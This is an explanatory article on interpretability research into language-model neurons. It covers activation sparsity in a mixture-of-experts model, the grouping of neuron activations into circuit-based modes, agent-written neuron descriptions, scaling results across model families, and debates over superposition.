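In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, tested whether a model needs its weak activations. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Another expert, called the shared expert, processes every token.

At each layer and token, the researchers kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2 per cent to zero. They left the shared expert unchanged. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9 per cent. If the loss started at 2, the probability the model gives the correct token would typically fall by about 6 per cent.

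We wouldn't expect this result with arbitrary axes. A random rotation makes a layer's coordinates look roughly like draws from a bell curve, and the largest 7.8 per cent of such draws account for only about 38 per cent of the total squared length. Setting the rest to zero would therefore remove most of that length.

The result supports concentrating on strong activations, but it doesn't settle the argument about superposition. Superposition works best for rare concepts, so a network that uses it heavily would also have neurons that are inactive most of the time. A small rise in average loss can also hide serious damage to performance on rare cases, as overall accuracy did when Zhou and colleagues removed the bed unit from an image classifier.

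### Grouping activations by circuit

Tigges and colleagues then asked how many jobs each neuron has. Most earlier researchers had grouped a neuron's activating texts by topic, which requires someone, or some program, to decide which topics are related. Tigges and colleagues group the activations by what the rest of the network is doing:

1. For each strong activation, they trace which earlier neurons caused it.
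2. They trace which later neurons use its output. Together, these connections form the activation's subcircuit.
3. They cluster similar subcircuits. Each cluster is a "mode", meaning one job that the neuron performs.

A neuron might be active on both "Denver" and "Rocky Mountain National Park". If the same earlier neurons activate it in both cases, and its output leads later neurons to promote "Colorado", then the two texts belong to one mode. If weather neurons activate it on a third text, and later neurons use its output to predict words about storms, then that text belongs to a second mode. One neuron in the study does respond to Colorado and has a rare mode for tornadoes.

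Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that mattered far more than the others. The rest had a few modes that the researchers could identify. The researchers accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

This way of counting avoids many arguments about topics, but it still depends on how much weight we give to causes and effects. The "John" neuron in Llama activates for password crackers and for evangelists, presumably because of different earlier neurons, and adds the same name each time. It has two jobs if we give more weight to causes, but only one if we give more weight to effects. We also have to decide how similar two subcircuits must be to go in the same cluster.

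Any clustering program will return clusters, so a small number of modes means little without a comparison. Tigges and colleagues therefore include random directions as a baseline. If neurons have clearer modes than random directions, their axes are special, as the rotation tests on image networks had already suggested. Deciding between neurons and learned features would require running the same procedure on autoencoder features.

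### Can the descriptions predict and replace a neuron?

Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to describe neurons, run experiments on them and revise the descriptions. They then tested the results in several ways.

In the detection test, a judge model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the passages that did not activate the neuron were random text. As with "the word stop", random text seldom contains the cases that a description gets wrong, so this result shows that the descriptions identify the right subject, but not that they are precise.

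The simulation test is harder. The researchers set a neuron to zero, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced its strong activations with values that a simulator had predicted from the description, token by token. This undid 73 per cent of the damage that could be undone. Suppose switching off a neuron adds 10 units of loss, of which at most 8 can be removed. The simulated activations would then remove about 5.8. Unlike a correlation, this measure gives more weight to errors that do more harm to the model's predictions. It applies only to strong activations, so a description can score well even if it doesn't cover weaker ones.

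The agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that a description identifies something that strongly activates the neuron. The neuron could still have other meanings, since a text about just one of them would be enough to produce such a high activation.

### More neurons per token in larger models

The sparsity result came from one model, so inneratom-ai repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The study, published on LessWrong on 28 November, held the rise in loss to the same 2.9 per cent and measured how many neurons each model had to keep. The table shows the four families of dense models, which have no experts or router.

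| Family | Sizes | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

In every family, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs is still about twenty times higher. Even 21.5 per cent is well above the 7.8 per cent that Tigges and colleagues reported.

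That 7.8 per cent also leaves out the shared expert. According to inneratom-ai, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule with the shared expert included. This fits a shared expert of 512 neurons per layer, since (320 + 512)/(4,096 + 512) is 18 per cent. If all the active neurons are ranked together, instead of always keeping the shared ones, 12 per cent are enough. So the model is still sparse by this measure, but less so than when the shared expert is left out.

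These counts are larger than the about 200 neurons in the circuits because here the model has to keep nearly all of its ability to predict ordinary text, whereas a circuit for verb agreement only has to preserve the choice between two verb forms in similar sentences. Explaining one decision may require reading a few hundred neurons, but explaining everything that goes into predicting one token in the largest Gemma model may require reading 286,000.

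The study is therefore evidence about how much work interpretation takes, not about whether each neuron is clear. According to 高, Cammarata told a reader that better-performing models are easier to interpret. This could be true of single neurons in a larger model even if the whole computation is harder to follow.

On clarity, the study also found that neurons in experts look unusually selective, meaning that their strongest activations fall on few different tokens. But each expert receives only the tokens that the router sends it. If a router sent one expert only numbers, every neuron in that expert would seem to specialise in numbers.

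To check this, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens into groups with k-means, a standard clustering method, instead of the router. In two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked almost as selective as they had with the router's groups, so the sorting accounted for much of their apparent clarity. inneratom-ai hasn't run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity. A planned follow-up will test Cammarata's 90 per cent figure by labelling neurons.

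### Easy text and difficult text

Even a description that works well on ordinary text may fail on unusual inputs. The LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that these inputs matter most, because one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour nobody has seen yet. It suggests judging an explanation by whether it lets us predict more about what the model will do than we could from reading the prompt.

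testingthewaters would like to see the methods tried on:

- prompts with a new pattern that the model has to learn on the spot
- random strings of words
- "glitch" tokens, which make models behave strangely
- system prompts and other texts that get special emphasis in training
- jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards

These aren't evidence against neurons, because the post reports no experiments and learned features would face the same problem. An autoencoder may be at a disadvantage, because its directions depend on the text used to train it, while the model's neurons stay the same whatever text it is given. But descriptions of neurons also come from particular texts, and in the BERT experiment they changed completely from one dataset to another. A Colorado neuron that becomes active in a jailbreak might be doing something its description doesn't cover.

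### Superposition in the stream but not in the neurons

Neurons could be easy to interpret even if superposition is common elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that the residual stream stores extra concepts in overlapping directions but that MLP neurons don't. The claim is about well-trained models near full capacity, since a network with spare capacity doesn't have to compress anything.

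Linsefors gives several reasons. First, if the stream and the neurons both used superposition, interference would cause too much noise. Second, the stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. In Llama 3.1 8B, 458,752 neurons write to a stream of 4,096 dimensions, which is 112 neurons for each dimension. Third, a network could correct some of the errors, but doing so would probably not be worthwhile.

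The last reason is experimental. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, splits a model's weights into components, rather than its activations. Linsefors, who was also involved in the project, points out that fewer MLP components were in use than there were neurons. If the layers were computing many more things than they have neurons, we would expect the opposite. This is suggestive, but the count depends on the method, which could merge several small computations into one component.

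If Linsefors is right, researchers would need learned directions to read the stream, but they could read the MLP layers neuron by neuron. A model could still store more facts than it has neurons, because neurons with clear meanings can work in combination, as the three neurons for a living female footballer would. Ten neurons that are each either on or off have 1,024 possible patterns.

The view that neurons are polysemantic still has defenders. Turner and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in August 2026, before Cammarata's essay, that each neuron's activation contributes to several features of the computation, in ways that depend on context. They see dictionary learning, which includes sparse autoencoders, as a way to address this. In November, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts at once. The two claims are compatible if the several features are usually related,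 or if a neuron's role changes with context but is simple each time. The models also differ, since Turner and colleagues studied a tiny one-layer transformer.

### What counts as one meaning?

Some of this disagreement would disappear if everyone counted the same way. Cammarata would say that the Titanic neuron has one main job with related offshoots, and a critic could say that it responds to a shipwreck, to voyages and to steam engines, but they would agree about every activation and every effect on the output. Counting poles, ignoring weak activations or grouping by circuit can each make neurons look clearer without changing any measurement.

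Other disagreements are about facts. One is whether a network ever groups concepts only because they seldom occur together. Superposition predicts such groups, while recursive generalization predicts that something always connects the grouped concepts. Another is whether later layers read combinations of neurons whose unwanted meanings cancel. If they often do, describing neurons one at a time will miss concepts the network uses, however good each description is.

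The neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found in small Pythia models would be good test cases. One responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven", and three others separate "social security" from other phrases only when researchers add their activations. The first neuron's pair of phrases is hard to explain as one idea gradually growing into another, though people said the same about cats and cars. Pythia's developers published copies of each model from many stages of training, so researchers could check whether the neuron's response to the second phrase developed from its response to the first. They could also check whether any later neuron uses the sum that separates "social security".
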